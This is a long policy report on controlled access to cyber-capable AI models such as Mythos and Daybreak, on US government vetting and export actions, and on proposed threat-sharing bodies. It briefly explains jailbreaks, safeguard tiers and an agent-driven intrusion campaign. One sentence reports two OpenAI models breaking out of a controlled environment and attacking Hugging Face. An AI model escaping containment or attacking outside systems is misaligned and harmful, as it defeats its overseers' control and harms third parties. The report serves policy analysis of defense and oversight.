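Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with roughly 50 partners it chose itself, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

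When Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, it chose those where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. No American water utility serves close to that many, so under this test a company that makes pump controllers is admitted long before the utilities that use them. This order makes sense if the aim is to repair as much as possible per partner, since one repair by the manufacturer can protect thousands of plants, but it works less well for a two-person utility that can't install the repair.

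Anthropic consulted its existing partners, open-source maintainers, the security industry and the US government before the June expansion, and each new partner had to meet its security requirements. It didn't publish those requirements, the names of the new partners or the number of organizations it had turned down. According to SecurityWeek, the Financial Times reported that the new partners included Okta, Samsung, NATO and ENISA. Of these, ENISA is the closest to an information-sharing body, because it serves as secretariat of the CSIRTs Network.

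### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously mostly loosened the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security professionals. The combined program has three tiers. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) describes the work each tier permits, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* explains who may apply.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply |
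|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Running a security center, analyzing vulnerabilities | Organizations, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers |
| Red Team Access | Also simulated break-ins and attack tests, but not work that could cause damage on a large scale | Organizations with a developer or enterprise account |
| Specialized Access | Testing the protections of power grids, air traffic, telephone networks, interbank transfers and government systems | A small number of organizations with a developer or enterprise account |

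Every tier includes Mythos, so moving up a tier gets an applicant fewer refusals. The model should decline if a Defense Access user asks for a full simulated break-in, but a Red Team user can go ahead with one. The tiers therefore work only as well as the software that sorts harmless requests from harmful ones. This design also lets Anthropic admit a lone researcher without giving that person everything a Glasswing partner has.

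Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access automatically. Anthropic vets new applicants for that tier with the US government, so it no longer decides alone who gets its least restricted model. People who use Claude through another company's coding tool can apply directly to Anthropic for the lower two tiers, but not for Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

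Some customers get Claude Mythos 5's findings without this kind of vetting. In August 2026, Anthropic added the model to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Scanner customers have much less room to direct the model at other people's systems than customers who can type any instruction.

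On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The same day, Anthropic made its newest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, available to vetted American public bodies through a government section of Amazon's cloud. Vetted users can therefore still get access during the pause, which makes the decision about who passes vetting more important.

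### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started from the view that many more defenders should have access. In April it was releasing one version of its model widely with strong safeguards and a more permissive version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said this would let companies such as local water utilities use advanced tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

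OpenAI required applicants to its Trusted Access program to give extra proof of identity and explain their professional use of the model. It didn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse and combined them with other measures. At the end of April it promised to extend the program to governments "at every level," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

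Later in the year OpenAI launched Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue uses the company's ordinary models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive jobs, such as testing a system by attacking it. By September thousands of people at 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak. A workspace is presumably one team's account, so there may be fewer than 2,000 separate organizations.

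OpenAI also reaches defenders through security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. They may use Daybreak Blue or Red in their products and in work for customers, but the customers don't get access to the model. A consultant might run Daybreak Red against a hospital's network, check the findings and explain which to fix. Depending on the job, the safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed limit on what the consultant may test, logs and human oversight.

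These partners already run a model on behalf of other organizations, which is one role a sector body might take. Unlike most sector bodies, they have customers who pay for the work and a large staff of analysts. Small utilities that can't afford a consultant are still left out, and OpenAI is trying to reach them with subsidies.

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help for defenders with few resources, aiming for them to use the access within six months. That is about 20 times what the federal government used to pay each year to run MS-ISAC, the information-sharing center for state and local governments. The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's contribution, because the company presumably valued access to its models at its own prices. OpenAI also did not explain what would happen after the six months to towns that had come to depend on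 the help.

Funding for access also doesn't solve the staffing problem. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that many of these organizations need more workers who understand the physical systems they are defending.

### The pilot with MS-ISAC

The pilot that OpenAI and MS-ISAC announced on September 3 is the clearest case so far of a sector body taking part in access to a cyber-capable model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it is due to last six months, so it would end in March 2027 if it began immediately.

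The participating public bodies and water systems use Daybreak to find flaws, check that they are real, decide which matter most and arrange repairs. The Center for Internet Security, which houses MS-ISAC, plans to include organizations that vary in size, region and skill, some of which may not be MS-ISAC members. The center and OpenAI then want to publish guidance that other public bodies can follow.

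MS-ISAC's role is to train and support the participants and to contribute its knowledge of how local governments work. The partners did not specify who selects the participants, but OpenAI's wider practice suggests that it makes the final decision. It describes Daybreak users as organizations it has approved, and it invites local governments to inquire through its own website. A town can therefore probably get Daybreak without MS-ISAC, which can probably do no more than vouch for a town, since OpenAI could still refuse it.

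OpenAI and MS-ISAC haven't announced how many organizations are taking part, whether they get Blue or Red, or how anyone will measure whether the participants' systems became safer. No results were public by early December. Both partners have reasons to want good results, since OpenAI wants customers and MS-ISAC, which lost most of its members when federal funding ended, needs to give towns a reason to pay for membership. Participants could easily record how many flaws remain unfixed a month after the model reports them, which would be much more useful to outsiders than a count of flaws found.

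Health-ISAC has a looser connection to the program. Its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidized access could bring essential security tools to hospitals in the "last mile," where they need them most. Hospitals will work with OpenAI too, but Health-ISAC hasn't said it will help choose which ones.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its 150 new partners. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process for the strongest models:

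1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to become "covered frontier models."
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
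4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or mention ISACs. Every step is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless warns that companies could come to feel they must follow the review periods and the trusted-partner tier.

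The order also addresses organizations that tend to be left out. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate." It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal agencies, so a rural hospital could get guidance and perhaps a service, but would not be entitled to either. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital that never gets a model could not sue under it. The order also set up a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

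### June 2026

The government restricted two companies' models in the weeks after the order, before anyone had finished the framework it called for.

The Commerce Department acted first, citing national security in an export-control order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Fortune (2026) dates the order to early June, while 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, dates it to the middle of the month. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline. It presumably couldn't identify foreign users quickly enough, since American customers may employ foreign engineers.

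By June 27 the government had given Anthropic permission to restore Mythos to selected organizations, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Access had widened by August, when Mythos 5 was scanning customers' code, and by October Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the general public with most cyber work blocked.

On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies the next day. It wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*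 (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, which would mean officials could refuse OpenAI's customers. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) also described case-by-case approval but couldn't establish what criteria officials were using.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and hadn't expected such tight limits. Axios reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and that the administration lifted the restrictions by July 8. The limited release lasted less than two weeks.

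OpenAI called its own case voluntary, and legally it was, but it had just seen the Commerce Department push a competitor's models offline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI framework. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

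Officials told the companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models for now (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Keeping the test secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. The reason for keeping the rules for choosing trusted partners secret is less clear. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for its testing standards and the basis of the export controls on Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has also asked the White House to publish the framework.

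### Federal agencies and allies

CISA did not have access to Mythos in April, but in June it became responsible for helping others get such models. Federal security teams now have a regular way to get access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) invites American public bodies to apply for Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud, which can also handle data covered by US arms export rules. OpenAI signed an agreement in September with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offers federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses, half-price usage and more support for their cyber defenders.

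Abroad, access has mostly followed alliances. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries in Glasswing's June expansion. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, though the list is incomplete because Anthropic gave the number as more than 15. In April, OpenAI began briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that their agencies could get vetted. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

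An ally can lose access even after a developer approves it. The export order arrived within weeks of Anthropic's expansion into more than 15 countries, and it applied to foreigners regardless of what they had done with the model. A French hospital group that had planned its security work around Mythos 5 would have had to stop using it. The US government also checks new applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and a middle power has little influence over that check.

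### Narrow or broad access

In June, Anthropic argued that it couldn't release a model with Mythos-level skills to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse. Limiting the model to a few partners gave them time to fix widely used software before attackers had similar tools.

Slow patching is another argument for narrow access. Around the time of the June expansion, Mythos had identified more than 23,000 potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic expected over 6,000 to prove severe. Only 75 of the critical and high-severity ones had patches, SecurityWeek reported. If maintainers are already that far behind, admitting another thousand organizations would mostly add to the backlog. Participants later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, about a quarter of them high-risk. In October Anthropic (2026)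 admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

Each additional organization also adds some chance of misuse. Suppose one in 1,000 approved organizations contains someone who will use the model to attack others. With 200 organizations, the chance of at least one such person is 18 percent, and with 2,000 it is about 86 percent. With 200,000, the scale Anthropic thinks defenders will eventually need, around 200 organizations would contain such a person.

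Supporters of broad access point to the defenders who have to wait. In July attackers hit water utilities in at least 12 states and caused several temporary shutoffs. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help, which they used to check their code and settings while the water kept running. Most of those utilities would never have qualified for Glasswing. Access can also save defenders time. Booz Allen, a consulting firm in Glasswing, had one analyst review eight working systems in twelve days, a job it says would have taken a larger team several months.

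The disagreement depends mainly on what attackers can get elsewhere. When only one developer has such a model, even a single bad user gains abilities unavailable elsewhere, so restricting access protects everyone. Once attackers can get similar abilities from another model, a restriction mostly slows defenders. If Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt are right about how far Chinese models lag, a Chinese model should have matched April's Mythos Preview by about November. The case for restricting access to Mythos Preview has therefore weakened a lot, but the case for restricting its much newer successors is still fairly strong.

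Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have become more similar. Anthropic now lets individuals apply, and OpenAI reserves its specialized models for approved organizations. They still differ mainly in their use of intermediaries. OpenAI lets a security company use Daybreak Red on its customers' behalf, whereas Anthropic keeps its top tier off other companies' platforms.

Vetting is also limited under either policy because it covers only the people who use a model. Checking applicants would not have prevented an incident during the summer in which two of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI.

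### The private club

The lists of early users partly support the complaint that developers run a private club. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organizations that had signed up for Trusted Access by mid-April. Eight are large financial firms, such as Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and none is a hospital or a water utility. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also founding partners of Glasswing. Three of those five sell security products, so early access could help them win customers from smaller rivals that had to wait.

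The developers had good reasons to start this way, since the founding partners write or maintain software that nearly everybody uses and have the staff to act on what a model finds. In June, Anthropic responded to complaints about its first list by expanding it to power, water, health care, communications and hardware. The October program went further by letting anyone apply, though admission is not guaranteed.

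The critics have a stronger case against the secrecy of these decisions than against the choice of partners. When Anthropic turns down a small security vendor, outsiders can't tell whether the vendor had poor security, came from the wrong country or wasn't important enough. The government's involvement has so far made this worse, because officials didn't publish their criteria for GPT-5.6 and have shown the framework mainly to the companies it covers.

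A developer could reasonably keep its partners' names private, since publishing them could help thieves choose which accounts to target. That reason doesn't apply to the admission rules. Openwall, for example, publishes its requirements for joining the mailing list that handles unpatched Linux flaws.

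## Sharing bodies built or proposed for AI threats

Developers, governments and researchers have been working on new bodies to share information about AI threats. None of these bodies chooses who may use a model like Mythos, and most would only pass on warnings about misuse or software flaws. They still matter because whoever grants access needs to know how people are already misusing the models.

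| Body | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Weaknesses in models, misuse, dangerous capabilities | Warnings to other members | Sharing since 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Probably AI companies | Threats involving AI | Alerts to companies and government | Planned |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, companies, anyone with a flaw to report | Software flaws, especially those found with AI | Ranked reports and fixes | Running since July |
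| Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials | Contacts with industry and civil society | Coordinated government policy | Announced in October |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | AI developers, cloud platforms | Signs of attacks by AI agents | Analysis and joint action against attackers | Proposed in May |
| AI threat fusion center | Government and AI developers | Intelligence and company data on misuse | A shared picture of the threat | Proposed in July |

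### Warnings among developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The member companies fund the forum. In March 2025 it announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

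The members might, for example, share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that works on Claude will often work on other companies' models, so a warning from Anthropic could give OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards before criminals try the same prompt there.

Sharing should be easier in the forum than in a large ISAC. Its six members form only 15 pairs, and each has security staff who can act on a warning. Free riding is also harder to hide, since a developer with millions of users could not plausibly go a year without any misuse to report. But the members are fierce competitors, and a company that reports a jailbreak admits that its safeguards failed. Detailed warnings stay among the members, so outsiders can't judge how useful they are, and a hospital under attack doesn't receive them.

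### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. It assigned the White House's cyber office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Department of Homeland Security to set it up jointly. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

In early 2026 the agencies were still discussing a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timeline and that the government was considering several options. In May, researchers still described the center as a proposal, and it doesn't seem to have opened since. Also in May, eight communications companies formed the C2 ISAC without waiting for a government design.

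The delay may be partly due to the question of who could join. A banking center admits banks, but nearly every company now uses AI. If only developers can join, the center will largely duplicate the Frontier Model Forum, with the government added. If users can join too, it will overlap with every existing ISAC. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group," though developers already had the Frontier Model Forum.

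Nobody has settled who would pay for such a center, either. AI companies could easily afford the fees, but a center that depended on that money might prioritize the developers' own problems, such as theft of their models, over the phishing emails that criminals write with those models.

### Gold Eagle

The administration has made more progress on software flaws. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026.

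Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an online platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University. Software sorts the reports, and the most important go to CERT/CC, the university's response team, which may contact the people responsible for the code. Gold Eagle is then supposed to help distribute fixes to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators, starting with the most urgent.

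If five companies use AI to scan the same open-source encryption library and find the same flaw, the library's volunteer maintainer may get five differently worded reports and have to work out that they describe one problem. A good clearinghouse would send the volunteer a single report, perhaps with a tested fix. It could also have asked four of the companies beforehand to scan something else.

Gold Eagle seems likely to use restricted models. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Mythos, would search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. If so, the public would benefit from what Mythos finds without getting access to the model. The administration hasn't named the participating companies, but Anthropic has said it will take part.

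The Gold Eagle clearinghouse can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle doesn't replace other reporting channels, so companies should still report active attacks through the usual incident channels. CISA advises them to keep using VINCE for traditional vulnerability reports, which is a little confusing because Gold Eagle also discloses flaws through VINCE.

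#### What the experts doubted

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed security experts, most of whom were skeptical. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said that coordinated scanning only affects those who agree to coordinate, and that researchers elsewhere will go on scanning what they like. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

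She also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and feared that reports could wait weeks or months. Keeping up with the 129,000 flaws that Glasswing participants verified between April and July would take about 215 full-time analysts, even at one hour per flaw. Gold Eagle will receive a small fraction of all flaws, and software can do much of the sorting, but even a tenth of that work would need more than 20 people. The White House (2026) wrote that the program uses the government's existing authorities and resources, so CERT/CC may not be getting much new money.

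Storing so many unpatched flaws in one place is dangerous. If 100 new flaws arrive each day and each stays secret for 45 days, CERT/CC's usual period, the database would hold 4,500 at any time, and more if the backlog grew longer. Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target for adversaries," and a single break-in could be worth more to a spy agency than years of its own searching.

The Treasury Department manages the clearinghouse, with CISA and the Pentagon contributing. One reason is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but Moussouris pointed out that Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers and software maintainers that CERT/CC and CISA have built. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a lawyer's warning that giving flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Office of the Comptroller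 of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of Treasury, so a bank that reports a flaw in its own software may want the same kind of barrier that NERC keeps between E-ISAC and its enforcement staff. The 2015 Act limits how regulators can use shared information, but it doesn't clearly cover everything Gold Eagle does and may expire.

Other critics thought the program was unnecessary. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, would prefer to restaff CISA, which Congress had already made responsible for this kind of coordination. Industry has also built its own versions. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. The security company Chainguard launched Athena with partners such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell. Someone who finds a serious flaw can now choose from at least four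 coordinators, besides the software's developers.

#### Where it could help

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, runs a rival program, so his support for part of Gold Eagle carries some weight. He thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and how to respond to them. Intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which could help a maintainer with 50 open reports decide which to fix first. The agencies could also help operators of old industrial equipment, who often can't install a patch and need another way to reduce the risk.

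Sector centers are well placed to pass on Gold Eagle's findings. WaterISAC sent its members a notice about the launch, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, much as it would forward any other federal announcement. But if the findings arrive as more bulletins, a two-person utility will lack the staff to act on them, as it does with ordinary alerts.

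There is little evidence of results so far. At the launch, the White House said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers. Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped." The useful baseline would be how long software makers and operators took to fix serious flaws before July. The number of reports VINCE receives would be a poor substitute, for the same reasons that indicator counts were a poor measure of AIS.

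Participation may also depend on early successes. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reported that the system's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Companies that already have working relationships elsewhere have no obvious reason to switch until Gold Eagle fixes something faster than those contacts would.

### The task force without CISA

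On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

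This group coordinates the government and is not a membership body, but companies could start taking their warnings to it. Its leadership would then matter. The director of national intelligence oversees the agencies that know most about foreign attackers, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, so a developer might think carefully before telling its chairman about a failed safeguard.

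CISA has been missing from public discussions of the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency's regional advisers and vulnerability scans give it contacts in places like small water utilities, where an intelligence official probably has none.

It is less clear how much CISA could contribute now. It has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and cut back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said in May that it lacked "the bench strength" to advise on AI (Axios, 2026, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*). Former CISA director Jen Easterly wanted the government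 to give the agency the power to work with AI developers on the worst flaws.

CISA still helps run Gold Eagle, and the executive order gave it the job of helping operators get security tools. A rural hospital that wants to use AI for defense could therefore find that Treasury manages the flaws, CISA issues the guidance, and a task force led by two other officials handles relations with the AI companies.

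### An exchange for attacks by AI agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a new international body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step as it goes. In September 2025, Anthropic found a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations, with the agents doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group.

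Anthropic could piece that campaign together because the attackers relied on its product. Attackers can make this harder by dividing the work among several companies' services. In February 2026, researchers discovered a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers had used both Claude and OpenAI's models. An attacker might ask one model to map a network and another to write a program, then rent a cloud server to run it. Each of these requests could also come from an ordinary engineer.

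Pooling the signs could help companies identify attackers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and three companies each notice something about the same customer that is 50 times as common among attackers as among other customers. One sign raises the chance that the customer is an attacker to only about 0.5 percent, which is too low for any company to ban them. If the signs are independent, all three together raise the chance to about 93 percent.

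The companies must first discover that they are dealing with the same customer, who has probably used different names. To do so, they would have to compare payment details, internet addresses or other traces, which raises privacy problems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend verifiable identifiers for AI agents. These would help with honest users' agents, but attackers have every reason not to use them.

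Small improvements in detection can make a large difference over a long attack. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated intrusion with 32 steps. If defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing each step, an attacker completes all 32 unnoticed about 52 percent of the time. At 5 percent per step, that falls to 19 percent. These figures hold only if the chances are independent, and detection doesn't help if nobody responds in time.

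The proposal is modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google and two nonprofits, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation, launched in 2024 to fight online fraud. A fake shop needs a web address, a server, advertisements and a way to take payments, usually from different companies. When one company discovers the fraud, it can send the details to the exchange, and the others can check their own records and stop serving the shop.

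AI developers, cloud platforms and other companies that AI agents depend on would send signs of attacks to the new exchange, which would analyze them and coordinate action against the attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard alert format to speed this up. They want governments and industry to plan the exchange and philanthropists to help pay for research, but nobody has committed to running or funding the exchange.

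This proposal comes closer to controlling access than the other bodies, because coordinated action could include closing accounts. In the example above, about 7 in 100 customers who showed all three signs would be innocent. A security researcher could easily be one of them, since researchers and attackers make similar requests, and the researcher might lose access to several developers' models on the same day. An exchange that coordinated account closures would need an appeals process. It would also miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, unless they used a member's services for another part of the attack.

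### A fusion center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center to bring government and developers together. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. American states set up fusion centers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that police and federal agencies could pool information.

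Hersman's main example is the government's decision on June 12 to force Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Anthropic described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak. The two sides had no agreed facts or standard process, so they made up the rules as they went, which she calls a "pickup game." Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government.

A common set of facts might have shortened or prevented those 18 days. Officials could have tested the jailbreak with Anthropic's engineers and compared it with intelligence about who was trying to use such methods. The Commerce Department would still have made the decision about access, but with the center's findings. The June episode also gives developers a reason to be wary of such a center, because a company that reports a jailbreak to it might see its best model taken offline a few days later.

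Hersman expects the next serious threat to come from biology. Cyberattacks are common and companies already have ways to share information about them, but misuse of AI in biology is rare and hard to recognize, and much of what governments know about people seeking biological weapons is highly classified. A center limited to cyber would be of little help with biological threats. The electricity sector's CRISP program is one model for handling secrets, because it gives utilities warnings based on classified intelligence without sharing the intelligence itself.

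### Whom a sharing body should protect

Mittelsteadt and colleagues don't think an ISAC is the right kind of body for attacks by AI agents. An ISAC exists to protect its members, but these attacks threaten the public, including people and organizations that belong to no ISAC. They also expect agents to attack many sectors at once, which would strain arrangements that divide defenders by sector and country.

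The campaign that Anthropic found illustrates the difficulty. It had roughly 30 targets in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. If half of them had belonged to an ISAC and a quarter of those had reported what happened, the centers would have received fewer than four reports, perhaps one in each sector, and each would have looked like an ordinary intrusion. Anthropic, by contrast, saw the attackers' use of Claude against all the targets together.

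There is still a good argument for the sector model, because detecting an attack is only half the job. If the exchange learned that agents were attacking pump controllers, somebody would still have to find the affected utilities, persuade them the warning was real, and explain how to keep the water running while they fixed the problem. WaterISAC knows far more about this than a cloud company does. The trials in which researchers emailed the owners of vulnerable machines suggest that a correct warning from a stranger often achieves little.

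Members also have a reason to pay for a body that protects them. MS-ISAC came closest to protecting everyone in its field, and it lost most of its members when the federal government stopped funding it. A body that protects the whole public would probably need public money too, and Congress or a president could withdraw that money just as suddenly.

The sector boundaries are less rigid than the criticism suggests, because the centers talk to each other. For example, a food company and an IT-ISAC member worked together to uncover payment fraud across several industries. Daniel told CyberScoop that policymakers could probably copy some existing sharing channels for AI threats, though he thought there was still much to learn about how those threats differ. If AI mostly leads to more phishing, banks can report it through the channels they already have.

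An exchange among AI and cloud companies could therefore look for attackers across sectors, while the sector centers turn its warnings into instructions that their members can follow. This would still leave out most small organizations. So few water utilities belong to WaterISAC that a warning sent only to members would miss almost all of them. The centers would also have to send urgent warnings to nonmembers, and someone other than their members would probably have to pay for that.

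## Which parts of access control a sector body could perform

Controlling access to an AI model involves at least seven tasks: setting the eligibility rules, checking each applicant's identity and purpose, ranking the applicants, monitoring what users do, reporting misuse, suspending users, and answering for any harm and hearing appeals. A sector body could do some of these well, but it has no means of doing others, mostly because the developer runs the model and keeps the logs.

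### Setting the eligibility rules

Developers write the admission rules today, and the US government has a growing say over their strongest models. Before Mythos existed, Kembery and Reed (2024) called the procedures for such decisions "ad hoc, opaque" and proposed that each developer publish how it decides. Industry now wants something similar. BSA (2026), the software industry's trade association, asked for a structured and predictable process that gives trusted defenders early access. The Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital want public rules on who is eligible, what participants owe in return, the order in which access expands, who convenes the process, and what happens to people who break the rules.

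Differential access is one way to decide who is eligible. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes three versions. A developer promotes low-risk tools to everybody, manages access to medium-risk ones, and by default denies the riskiest to all but a few chosen defenders. It chooses these defenders based on how safely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them.

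A sector body can help most by identifying who depends on whom. WaterISAC could find out which small utilities supply a hospital or a military base, which an AI developer would struggle to do. Sector bodies know much less about their members' skill, since most admit members by type of organization. FIRST and Openwall do test applicants' ability, but their members are response teams and software distributors.

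The two criteria can also conflict. A two-person utility that supplies the only hospital in its county ranks high on importance but very low on ability. It could do little with a login, but refusing it access leaves the hospital exposed, so somebody else probably has to use the model on the utility's behalf.

Some applicants may not need the restricted model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A sector body could tell its members which jobs a cheaper model handles well enough, which would shorten the queue for the expensive one.

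### Checking identity and purpose

A sector body is best suited to verifying identity. It already has a named contact at each member firm, and a phone call to a known number would probably have stopped the impostor who joined the FBI's InfraGard network. Several developers could also rely on one check, so a utility wouldn't have to prove that it is a utility to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately.

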